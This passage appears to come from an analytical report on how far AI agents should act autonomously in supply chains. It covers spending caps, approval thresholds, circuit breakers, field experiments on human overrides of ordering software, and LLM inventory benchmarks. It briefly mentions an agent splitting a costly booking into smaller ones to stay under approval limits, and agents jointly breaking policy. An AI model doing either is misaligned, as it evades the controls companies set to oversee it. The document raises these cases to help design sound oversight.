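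Limiting AI to advice can also delay urgent decisions. Supporters of the bounded role can answer much of this objection by pointing to the software that companies already have. Optimisers set picking routes in an instant, without a language model. In planning, much of the delay comes from working out what to do rather than from clicking "approve". Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a winter storm that closes a factory for a week. Instead of waiting for the data-science team, the planner can ask the AI for a plan that avoids the factory, see at once what it would cost and which customers would go short, and make her decision the same morning.

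Limiting AI to advice doesn't work when a decision requires both understanding language and acting quickly. If a carrier emails at two in the morning that a refrigerated truck has broken down, an agent that may only advise has to wake someone up or let the food spoil. A company could pay for a planner on call, and probably should for a large, costly load, but this gets expensive for hundreds of small problems a night.

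Supporters also need to define what they mean by AI. If the limit applies to all trained models, Alibaba would need people to review its system's orders, which could use up most of the savings. If it applies only to language models, Alibaba's system could stock whole warehouses without review, while a language-model agent would be barred from ordering even minor supplies such as packing tape. The most sensible limit would probably apply to any software, whatever its technology, until the company has tested it on the decision in question. But that limit would be temporary, because an agent that passes the test should be allowed to act.

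Even published advocates of restraint accept some autonomous action by AI. The TechRadar article predicts that "contained environments" will automate quickly. ketteQ warns about full autonomy but sells agents that adjust plans and start workflows by themselves within limits a manager sets.

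## The case for AI that acts within fixed limits

Supporters of the middle view would let software act alone where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, require human approval elsewhere, and enforce hard limits in both cases. Even a cautious company might let an agent replace the broken-down refrigerated truck at two in the morning, provided the new truck costs less than 1,500 dollars and comes from a carrier the company already uses.

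Companies already limit their employees' authority this way. A purchasing clerk can typically sign for orders up to a fixed sum and needs a manager's signature above it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) argues that institutions in general delegate authority by approving rules rather than every individual action. It calls the set of actions an agent may take by itself a "delegation envelope". The agent can act freely inside the envelope, but it must ask at the edge and either hand the decision over or do nothing outside it.

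Some of the support comes from researchers with no software to sell. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues at universities in Denmark and Canada argue that companies should set an agent's autonomy according to the decision and the company's place in the supply chain.

The World Economic Forum is harder to place. Its articles on supply chains lean towards full autonomy. *Harnessing AI technology to build autonomous supply chains* (2025) recommends a phased approach, but its end goal is a supply chain with "minimal human intervention". *Why autonomous orchestration is the next frontier in supply chain management* (2025) would leave people to handle only exceptions and strategic disruptions. The Forum's work on AI agents in general is closer to the middle view. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*,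 treats an agent's autonomy and permissions as "design choices" that should depend on its task and the risks. The fullest account is a playbook, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), which the Forum produced with Capgemini. Capgemini has a commercial interest because it advises companies on adopting AI.

### Five criteria

Supporters of this view don't all use the same checklist, but five criteria cover most of what they propose.

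1. Cost of an error. An oversized carton wastes a little cardboard, while a half-empty trailer wastes half the price of the trip.
2. Whether the company can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the action itself and not on who authorises it. A container on the wrong ship is just as hard to recover if a manager approved the booking.
3. How soon it shows. This takes minutes for a picking route but can take weeks for an ordering rule.
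4. How far it spreads. The wrong box affects one customer, but a wrong forecast can change the orders of every warehouse that uses it, and then those of its suppliers.
5. Private information. A buyer may know about a planned promotion, for example.

The first four criteria describe how much damage a mistake can do, so they determine how tight the limits should be. Private information determines whether a person can improve the decision. If a buyer knows nothing that the software doesn't, her approval may add little except delay, even for an expensive order. A spending cap or a longer trial would probably protect the company better. The next section looks at how often people do know better than the software, and whether companies should limit human overrides too.

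Good performance alone isn't enough reason to let an AI system act on its own. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an AI system for engineers that is able to take actions but may only make recommendations. Nobody can independently verify its outputs, and a wrong choice of equipment size can't be corrected once the equipment is down the well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also lists cost, reversibility and the difficulty of checking a result among the aspects of a delegated task.

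The evidence that position in the supply chain matters is weaker. Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 simulations of a four-stage chain in which language-model agents placed the orders, and varied how independently one agent worked. Costs fell when the distributor had more autonomy but rose when the retailer did, with no clear pattern for the factory or the wholesaler. The researchers suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter oversight. However, the simulated user approved every request, so asking for approval could never correct a mistake. The simulations also covered only ten weeks, and retailers met just 29% of demand on average, so the result is hard to apply to a normal business.

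### One late shipment

Suppose a retailer has 400 espresso machines on their way by rail from a port. It sells 20 a day at a profit of 60 dollars each, and its stock will last five days, until the shipment is due. An agent that reads the carriers' messages finds that the container is still at the port and will arrive ten days late. These are the options, with invented figures:

| Response | Extra cost | Profit lost on missed sales | Total |
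|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 12,000 dollars | 12,000 dollars |
| Reroute by truck, arriving three days late | 1,500 dollars | 3,600 dollars | 5,100 dollars |
| Fly in 200 machines from the manufacturer | 9,000 dollars | None | 9,000 dollars |
| Buy 200 similar machines from a new supplier at 170 dollars instead of 150 | 4,000 dollars | None | 4,000 dollars |

On these figures, the agent should switch supplier. But switching is also the hardest option to undo, and the figures don't include the quality of the new machines or how the usual supplier would react.

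The simplest guardrail is a cap on spending or quantity. Here the retailer limits the agent to 10,000 dollars per late shipment and 200 extra machines, which rules out the 34,000-dollar order to the new supplier. The cap should be in the payment or ordering system, where the language model's output cannot change it. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) instead put such rules in the agent's instructions and had it check each action against them. One rule required human approval for orders above 10,000 dollars. In ten runs with a 45,000-dollar order, the agent asked for approval nine times. It made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs overall, which is respectable for a judgement but not reliable enough for a hard limit. Bandara and colleagues recommend adding a deterministic safeguard where a rule must always hold.

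A cap limits what the agent spends, but a mistake can do far more damage than that amount. Sending the container to the wrong city costs only 1,500 dollars in freight but strands machines worth 60,000 dollars. Lists of permitted suppliers, carriers, destinations and actions can prevent this. The World Economic Forum's playbook sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. In this case, the agent may book any of three known carriers to the retailer's own warehouses and may arrange air freight under certain conditions. It may not buy from an unlisted supplier, but it can ask one for a quote and pass the quote to a buyer.

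Air freight is conditional on approval because the agent may not book anything above 2,000 dollars alone. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which uses a purchasing agent as an example, proposes showing the reviewer the proposed terms, the evidence for them and the rule that triggered the review. For the espresso machines, the planner should also see the cheaper reroute. The company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Every day without stock costs 1,200 dollars, so the agent could fall back on the truck, which it may book without approval.

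The retailer might also want to give planners time to veto an action. At ten o'clock, the agent says it will book the truck at noon, and a planner who knows the shop is about to drop this model can stop the booking. This works only if waiting does little harm and the window closes before the action becomes hard to undo. A two-hour delay matters little when five days of stock remain, but it could ruin a load of fish that is warming up. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent acts but a person can inspect the result before it becomes final.

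An automatic stop halts the agent when its output looks abnormal. If the retailer usually has three or four late shipments a week and the agent suddenly finds 60 in an hour, the tracking feed has probably broken. The stop should trigger before the agent books 60 trucks for $90,000. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such "circuit breakers" because failures can build up over several actions before anyone notices.

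SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, by an executive at the consultancy Altimetrik, recommends starting with an alert for results outside the expected range, such as a route with too many stops. It also suggests running an older model on the same data and raising an alert when its results diverge from the current model's. Neither method would catch an isolated, needless reroute that looks ordinary.

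Before any of this, the retailer can run the agent alongside the old process. The agent receives the same messages as the planners and records what it would have done, while the planners decide as usual without seeing its answers. Its mistakes in this trial therefore don't affect any shipments. But late shipments are rare, so the trial may take months to produce much evidence. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 40 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. The trial also can't show how a carrier would have responded to a booking that the agent never made.

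The next step is to release the agent at one warehouse, with low limits. Mistakes then affect only one site, and the company can compare that site's results with the others'. A single site won't show the company what happens when 30 warehouses try to book the same trucks on the same morning, so it should add sites gradually. The World Economic Forum advises companies to expand an agent's authority only after it has met standards set in advance. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, warns that pressure for productivity leads teams to delegate more, and recommends making it routine to hand work back to people.

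### Where six decisions would go

Applied to everyday work, the five criteria lead to roughly this arrangement:

| Decision | Main considerations | Degree of delegation | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking route | An error costs minutes and ends with the next route | Act with no routine check | Closed aisles and safety rules |
| Carton size | Small waste, easy to correct | Act with no routine check | Alert if packaging costs jump |
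| Routine reorder | Errors can repeat and reach suppliers | Act within limits | Caps on quantity and weekly spending, listed suppliers |
| Moving workers between tasks | Easy to reverse, but the shift manager may know who is unwell | Act unless vetoed | Only tasks a worker has trained for |
| Rerouting a late shipment | Hard to undo once the goods are moving | Act within limits, with approval for costly bookings | Listed carriers and destinations, automatic stop |
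| New supplier contract | Large, lasting commitment that depends on private information | Recommend, or act after approval | No power to sign alone |

Few dispute the first two rows or the last. SupplyChainBrain recommends letting teams deploy AI for carton selection without central review, but having the head of supply chain scrutinise any model that chooses between full and shared truckloads for the whole network. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes sending any multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds the agent's limit to the procurement director.

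Routine reorders are more contentious. *Agent-Native Applications* lets the agent place them alone, whereas Bandara and colleagues' first rule requires a human to confirm every purchase order, on the grounds that orders can't be undone. This rule would make their separate $10,000 threshold redundant and would be impractical for a company the size of Alibaba. Many suppliers accept cancellations until they ship, so a cap is probably enough for most routine orders.

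### Objections to fixed limits

Critics can fairly call the thresholds arbitrary. Bandara and colleagues justify theirs by saying that high-value orders carry significant financial risk, which would support 5,000 or 50,000 dollars equally well. Supporters reply that a company can calculate how much to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of actions that an agent should take without review:

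a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly unreviewed errors build on each other. If a review costs 10 dollars, the expected harm is 3 dollars and β is 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If the expected harm rises to 8 dollars, the share drops to 8%, and above 10 dollars a person should review every action.

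The formula treats every review as fully effective, and a new user won't know h or β, so the first threshold will still be a guess, as approval limits for employees often are. The company can adjust it after seeing how often the agent makes mistakes and what they cost, which a later section examines.

A second problem is that many small permitted actions can add up to a large one. The agent could split the 9,000-dollar air shipment into five bookings of 1,800 dollars, each below the approval threshold. Limits per shipment, per week and per supplier can prevent this if all the company's agents share the same budget. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can break company policy together even when each follows the rules. *Agent-Native Applications* also proposes software that monitors patterns over a quarter. If an agent's negotiations with new suppliers repeatedly come close to revealing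 confidential information, the software would lower the agent's limits or require human review of those suppliers.

These replies apply only to what the company has thought to measure. An agent can stay within its budget while gradually moving all its freight to one carrier, which can then raise its prices. It can also place bad orders without exceeding a cap. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) tests limits on agents' actions in a simulated supply chain, and a later section gives the measured effect of a budget cap.

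Limits set for normal demand can also cause problems during a crisis. If a strike closes the port and 60 shipments really are late, the automatic stop halts the agent and leaves the planners with 60 urgent cases at once. A company could prepare higher emergency limits that a named manager can activate for a few days. Bandara and colleagues instead require human review of every change of supplier during a disruption, whatever its value. A company could do both by raising the cap for trucks from known carriers while tightening the rules on new suppliers. But more human review isn't automatically safer in a crisis, as Alibaba's experience during the lockdowns shows.

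### Where the three views disagree

The disagreements between the three views come down largely to five questions of fact:

- Do people improve the software's decisions? If their changes usually make things worse, approvals and vetoes are a waste of money, and the case for autonomy is stronger. If they often have useful private information, companies should keep them involved.
- Do ordering errors fade or grow along a supply chain? If they grow, a limit that looks safe for one company may be too loose for the chain as a whole.
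- What does a mistake cost, and how fast does it spread? Autonomy makes sense where waiting for a person costs more than the mistakes that person would prevent.
- Can a supervisor catch a mistake in time? The middle view relies on people for the largest and least reversible decisions. If they approve whatever they see, only the hard limits still offer protection, and a company may prefer not to let AI act on those decisions at all.
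- Can a company reconstruct a decision afterwards? Without a reliable record, it can't tell whether an agent made a good decision or was lucky, and has little basis for raising its limits.

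## Whether people improve the software's decisions

Approvals and vetoes are worthwhile only if people's changes improve the software's decisions. To find out whether they do, a company has to choose at random whether the buyer's order or the software's takes effect. It can't just compare the orders buyers changed with those they left alone, because buyers pick out orders that already look unusual. Retailers in the United States, China and Europe have run such randomized experiments. Overrides lowered profit in some and raised it in others, depending largely on what people knew and why they intervened.

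### New products and old ones

A US retailer of replacement car parts built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store from data such as local car registrations and the weather. The tool flagged slow sellers for removal from the shelf, but the buyers overrode more than half of its choices and kept the parts. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the buyers had useful knowledge that the tool lacked. They had the company follow the overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

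Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The net effect was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

The likely reason is that dealers replace broken parts while a car is under warranty and order them from the manufacturer, so an independent retailer has almost no sales history for its forecast. The manufacturer already knows which parts are failing, and buyers told the researchers that they talk to suppliers all the time. For a fuel pump that has sold for ten years, the tool has the full sales record and the buyer has little to add. This explanation comes from interviews, not from the experiment. The trial also tested only whether to keep or drop slow sellers, so buyers who do poorly at that may still be good at choosing which parts to add.

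A retailer could let buyers overrule the tool only for parts with less than, say, a year of sales. If it looked only at the average, it would ban overrides and lose the gain on new parts.

Another option is to let people correct the inputs to the calculation but not the result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested this at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast, and an inventory algorithm then calculated how much to stock. Profit rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. For example, a merchant who hears from a supplier that a certain pump fails often can raise its forecast from 20 a year to 30 without having to judge which of several hundred stores should carry it.

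New products alone probably don't explain that gain. Of the 17,476 products that Kesavan and colleagues studied, 521 (3%) were in the growth stage. If the other 97% had gained nothing, profit on the new products would have had to rise by about 165%, assuming that new and old products earn similar amounts. The merchants therefore seem to have improved some forecasts for established products too. The two experiments also differed in their tools and decisions, so the switch from outputs to inputs may not explain the whole difference in results. But both results fit the idea that people are better at supplying a missing fact than at redoing the calculation.

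### Overrides that save effort

People often override software for reasons unrelated to missing information. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm designed to minimize empty space tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time.

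Some packers had better information than the software. For instance, a packer can see that a winter coat squashes flat, while the database may list it as a large rigid block. Others were unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. If five items fit only when each lies at a particular angle, a packer in a hurry will use a bigger box.

Sun and colleagues changed the algorithm, though Alibaba could instead have enforced the instructions more strictly. They used machine learning to predict which packages a worker was likely to switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. It can allow more room from the start, so workers don't waste time on a box that won't close. The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5%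 to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

These gains are useful but modest. Workers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, and a company has to weigh the time saved against the extra cardboard and truck space that roomier boxes use. The experiment also took place before mid-2020. It mainly shows that a company can learn from overrides even when the individual override is a poor decision. If packers keep rejecting the same kind of instruction, it probably doesn't fit some part of the work.

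Effort also mattered at a Japanese company that runs drinks vending machines. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi gave its workers algorithmic advice on which drinks to stock. The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice, and HKUST (2022) reports that they mainly blamed the extra work. They became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts. That is useful, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts were good.

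People can also mistime orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers attributed this pattern to behavioural biases, though a few managers may have known about a local event or a late truck.

### Limiting overrides instead of banning them

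If some overrides contain good information and others only save effort, a company would like to keep the good ones. The simplest way is to ration them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tried this at a Chinese retailer that has more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules:

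| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Workers who could override the software freely removed stock that would have sold. When limited to two changes, workers still achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock, but without losing sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers choosing better products to change under the limit.

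Suppose a worker wants to cut six products in a machine. She has a good reason to cut two of them, because the office next door has closed and nobody buys the lunch boxes any more, and each of these cuts saves 3 dollars. The other four cuts are hunches that lose 2 dollars each. If she can override the software freely, the company loses 2 dollars on the machine. With a limit of two overrides, the company gains 6 dollars if she picks both good cuts, and still gains 1 dollar if she picks one good cut and one hunch.

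Limited overrides clearly beat unrestricted ones in this trial, but their advantage over no overrides is much less certain. For a company with 10 million dollars in annual sales, a 30% margin, stock worth 500,000 dollars and a yearly holding cost of 20% of the stock's value, unrestricted overrides would save about 2,000 dollars in holding costs but lose about 36,000 in profit on missed sales. Limited overrides would save about 1,300 dollars. A fall in sales of only 0.05% would cancel that saving, and hardly any experiment could detect so small a change. The saving is larger if much of the stock spoils, as fresh food does, or if the freed space can hold something that sells better.

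The benefits were greatest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products in the growth stage. The growth-stage result matches the one for car parts, which came from another country and involved very different goods. In a simulation, tailoring the rule to the individual case raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but no company has confirmed this figure in practice.

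The experiment limited only reductions, so it doesn't show whether companies should also limit increases. A fixed limit also works badly when everything changes at once. If a school closes for the holidays, every product in its machine needs a reduction, and two reductions won't be enough. The company needs a way for someone to lift the limit, just as it needs emergency limits for an AI agent.

Zalando, the online fashion retailer, tested a different filter, which ranks overrides by the software's forecast of their results. Its pricing algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can replace these discounts with a deeper one that applies in every country. They follow fashion closely and may spot a fading trend before it appears in the sales data, but a discount that clears stock in one country can be deeper than necessary in another. *Human-Machine Interactions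 in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company. Three of the four authors work for Zalando.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for which the software predicted that the managers' discounts would do worst. Zalando blocked these discounts for a random half of the product groups for 15 days, without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profit more than tripled, from a small base because some of these products had been losing money at the managers' prices. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products and blocked every discount in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had discounted, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no clear change overall, but blocking the better-ranked half of the discounts reduced profit. Zalando would therefore do best to accept that half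 and refuse many of the other discounts.

Because this filter judges managers' decisions by the software's own forecast, it is most likely to reject a decision when the manager knows something the forecast has missed. Under a ration, the manager makes that choice instead. Zalando's results suggest that such cases were too rare to make the low-ranked discounts worthwhile as a group, but two weeks is too short to see what happened to the clothes that didn't sell. For example, a winter coat that isn't marked down in January may need a much deeper discount in March.

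### A language model that overrules the formula

None of these experiments used a language model. An AI agent that reads product descriptions and notices missing deliveries could supply some of the judgement that companies now get from people. Baek and colleagues tested this on InventoryBench, their collection of 1,320 ordering problems, and then asked whether a person still improves the decisions.

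Each problem concerns one product. In 720 of them, the researchers generated the demand from ten patterns, such as a steady average, a sudden jump or a slow decline. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 H&M products. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or unpredictably, and in the unpredictable version a quarter of them never arrive. The ratio of profit per unit to holding cost also varies, from 1:1 to 19:1. The score is:

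score = (profit on sales − holding costs) / (profit per unit × total demand)

A loss counts as zero. A score of 1 would mean serving every customer without holding a leftover unit. Nobody can achieve that, because demand is uncertain and every problem starts with an empty shelf, so 0.5 can be a respectable result. If customers want 500 kettles over 50 days and each kettle earns $4, the most anyone could earn is $2,000, and each 0.01 of the score is worth $20.

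Across all the problems, the best of the four ways of using the formula and the language model was to let the model change the formula's order. The picture changes when deliveries are reliable:

| Who decides | Generated demand, reliable deliveries | H&M demand, reliable deliveries | All 1,320 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.494 |
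| Formula recommends, language model decides | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.538 |
| Language model estimates inputs, formula decides | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.501 |

When deliveries were reliable, the best arrangement was for the language model to correct the forecast and leave the arithmetic to the formula, much as the merchants did at the spare-parts chain. When orders went missing, both arrangements that left the final order to the formula scored below 0.25, while the language model that could overrule the formula scored 0.385. In one case, the formula, which had no input for lost goods, counted 936 units as on their way and recommended ordering nothing. The language model identified several shipments as long overdue, wrote them off, and ordered 210 units.

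The language model also made mistakes that people make, such as treating random variation as a lasting change. In a problem where demand varied around 100, one period came in at 145. The model treated this as a new, higher level of demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand in that period was 115, and it soon fell below 100. On problems with such steady demand, the formula alone scored 0.802, better than any arrangement with a language model.

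The language model alone also barely adjusted its stock to the costs. The more a unit earns compared with the cost of holding it, the more often a company should accept leftover stock. When the profit on a unit rose from 1 to 19 times the holding cost, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% under the language model alone. These figures are for Gemini 3 Flash. A formula's recommendation may not help every language model. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.461 when it could overrule the formula and 0.460 alone, apparently because it largely ignored the recommendation.

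### Final say or occasional guidance

In the classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed three H&M products: a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Swimsuit orders arrived immediately and blazer orders after one period, but a quarter of the trouser orders never arrived. Besides the two versions described earlier, in which people either made each final decision or only guided the AI, the experiment included a third, in which they saw only the formula's recommendation before deciding. Each participant used a different version for each product, in random order.

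Baek and colleagues also ran the software by itself on the same three products, the language-model version 100 times on each.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula recommends, language model decides | 0.482 |
| The same AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula and language model recommend, person decides | 0.534 |

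People who made each final decision did better than both the AI alone and people who only guided it. In the kettle example, their score of 0.534 is worth $1,068, against $964 for the AI alone and $928 for the AI with guidance. Their leads over both are too large to be luck. The small gap between the AI alone and the AI with guidance could well be chance, so occasional guidance didn't measurably help.

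Participants improved on the AI with the same kind of reasoning the AI used to improve on the formula. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than it recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. When trouser orders went missing and the language model did not detect the loss, they ordered more trousers. They also reacted quickly after a jump in demand. Those who could only give guidance often saw the same problems, and one told the AI to ignore the in-transit stock because it was inaccurate. But the AI still had to turn a remark such as "be conservative" into a number, and the participant had to wait up to four periods to correct it. Baek and colleagues accept that a better model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

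If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the average score with the AI can beat both the average for people alone and the AI's own average, even though no individual has gained. The researchers ruled this out as the full explanation by comparing how scores were distributed. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own decisions and the AI's. If only 20% score 0.5 or less when working with the AI, at least 60% must have gained from the combination. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants gained, depending on the product. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and the average gain per person was clear only for the swimwear. For the blazer, where the AI did well by itself, the estimated average gain was slightly negative.

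### Why a classroom flatters the person

The participants had only one product to think about and no other work. A buyer who manages thousands of products can't study the language model's reasoning before each order. A later section covers how people's attention changes when they must check many correct answers.

The students also had nothing at stake, since the game was voluntary and anonymous and did not affect grades. A student who thinks the AI is wrong can freely act on that judgement. A buyer may order extra because an empty shelf gets her into trouble while a full storeroom doesn't, or may follow the software because nobody gets blamed for that. Real stakes could also make people more careful, so it isn't clear which way their absence biases the result. The students also lacked the private information that made overrides worthwhile for new car parts. They had no supplier to call and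 saw much the same data as the AI.

The choice of products matters too. Lost trouser orders gave people an easy chance to beat the software, because the formula counted missing goods as if they were still coming. A company could fix that by writing off any order several periods late, which would remove some of the human advantage even if people performed just as well as before.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis pooling the results of many earlier experiments. As Baek and colleagues summarise it, teams of people and AI frequently fail to beat the better of the two working alone. A team can fail this demanding standard even when the software improves the person's decisions. Suppose a buyer makes 70 good decisions out of 100, the software makes 80, and the two together make 76. A vendor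 could truthfully advertise a gain of six good decisions over the buyer alone, but a company deciding whether to keep the buyer in the process should count a loss of four compared with using the software alone.

The two findings are compatible. In the classroom, people with the formula and the AI performed almost equally well, scoring 0.466 and 0.482. They didn't always make the same mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. For mature car parts, the tool was better than the buyers, who mostly replaced good decisions with worse ones. A team gains when the person can tell which of the software's decisions are wrong, and this becomes harder as the software's mistakes become rarer.

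The advantage people showed in the classroom may therefore not last. Better models will presumably learn to spot missing orders and to cut blazer orders in summer, but they won't learn from sales data what a supplier told a buyer in conversation. A company that plans to keep people involved for several years should rely more on what they know that the software doesn't than on how well they reason about the data it already has.

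### When overrides help

The best reason for a buyer to override the software is having information the software lacks. If the company asks buyers to write down the fact behind each change, such as "the supplier reports many early failures", someone can check later whether it was true. A change based only on a feeling that the number looks high deserves less trust. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the company should put it into the software. Promotions are an obvious example, since an agent with access to the marketing calendar doesn't need a buyer to report them.

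Overrides also work better when they are few and large. Baek and colleagues report that Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. People usually have a particular reason for changing a forecast from 100 to 300, but probably not for changing one from 103 to 100. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets later combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it.

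A more accurate forecast isn't always more profitable, so this finding may be consistent with the vending experiment, in which workers with free overrides lost sales by cutting too much. A shop loses 4 dollars for each kettle sale it misses and 1 dollar a day for each unsold kettle, so a planner who trims the forecast may make it more accurate and still lose money. The motives may also differ, since planners who cut a forecast may be correcting their colleagues' optimism, while a worker who cuts a restocking order may want less to carry. A company should therefore judge overrides by profit wherever it can, and shouldn't copy a rule such as "trust the cuts" from one job to another.

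Incentives can lead knowledgeable people to make bad decisions. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a stocking model for both company-owned and independent stores. Their overrides reduced stock only 7% of the time for company stores but 37% of the time for independent stores, in line with the independent owners' preferences. These changes made decisions worse because the managers often left out products that would probably have sold. Even with the same skill, the managers could have produced different results for the two kinds of store because they were trying to please different people.

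To solve that, the company has to change what it rewards, or remove the override where the person's interest differs from its own. If workers avoid a new product because it means extra lifting, for example, the company could pay them for the lifting. More training won't solve the problem. The same question of differing interests arises for Amazon's warehouse managers, who can override staffing software, as a later section describes.

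For the decisions in the previous section, this evidence supports a narrower human role than general approval. A buyer should probably be able to change a forecast for a new product and give the reason, but not adjust hundreds of routine orders by a few units each. The shift manager's veto is easier to defend because she may know, for example, that a worker has a bad back. But no experiment described here tested staffing, and a veto made to avoid an awkward conversation could look the same in the records as one made for a good reason.

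Each company can test its own overrides as the car-parts retailer did. It could ignore one in ten at random, except those that concern safety or an emergency, and after a few months compare the results with those of the overrides it followed. The company loses a tenth of the overrides' benefit during the test if they are good, but if they are bad, it has evidence from its own products and staff and can stop paying people to make them.

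## How ordering errors grow in a supply chain run by AI agents

The experiments in the previous section measured how each decision affected the company that made it, but an order also affects the supplier. If an AI agent orders 12 kettles when the shop needed 8, the supplier may mistake the extra four for rising sales and order more than 12 from the factory. To find out whether such errors fade or grow along the chain, researchers mostly use a game that business schools have used for more than half a century.

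### The Beer Game

Four players each run one echelon, or stage, of a supply chain for beer: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player ships what the echelon below has ordered, as far as stock allows, and decides how many cases to order from the echelon above or, at the factory, how many to brew. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50, and a case that a player owes but can't yet deliver (the backlog) costs $1. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Together they try to keep the total cost low.

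In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from then on.

Suppose all four players use a base-stock rule, like the kettle retailer's, with a target of four weeks of forecast orders. Each week, they move their forecasts a quarter of the way towards the latest order. When customers buy 8 cases in week 5, the retailer's forecast rises from 4 to 5 and its target from 16 to 20. It has to replace the 8 cases it sold and add 4 to reach the new target, so it orders 12. The wholesaler receives that order in week 6 and sees demand triple. Its forecast rises to 6 and its target to 24, so it orders 12 plus 8, or 20. The distributor and the factory react in the same way (figures rounded):

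| Week | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 68 | 36 | 18 | 2 |

Customers wanted 4 more cases a week, and the factory responded by brewing 64 more. By week 13 it was brewing only about 2, because the supply chain was already full of beer. The bullwhip effect is this growth in order swings at stages further from the customer. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures it as the ratio of demand variability between two neighbouring stages of the chain.

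The delays, and the fact that each player sees only its neighbour's orders, are enough to cause these swings without any player miscalculating. People often make the swings worse by forgetting about beer already on its way. In the example, the retailer owes its customers 4 cases at the end of week 6 and 8 at the end of week 7, because nothing it has ordered since the jump can arrive before week 8. A player who looks only at the backlog will order the same missing cases again every week, and all of these duplicate orders will eventually arrive.

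### Four agents instead of four players

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents. The team's later and more technical paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, also measures how much the results vary. In each run, all four agents use the same language model. Each week, an agent reads its stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers did 30 runs of 25 weeks with each model, keeping demand and instructions the same.

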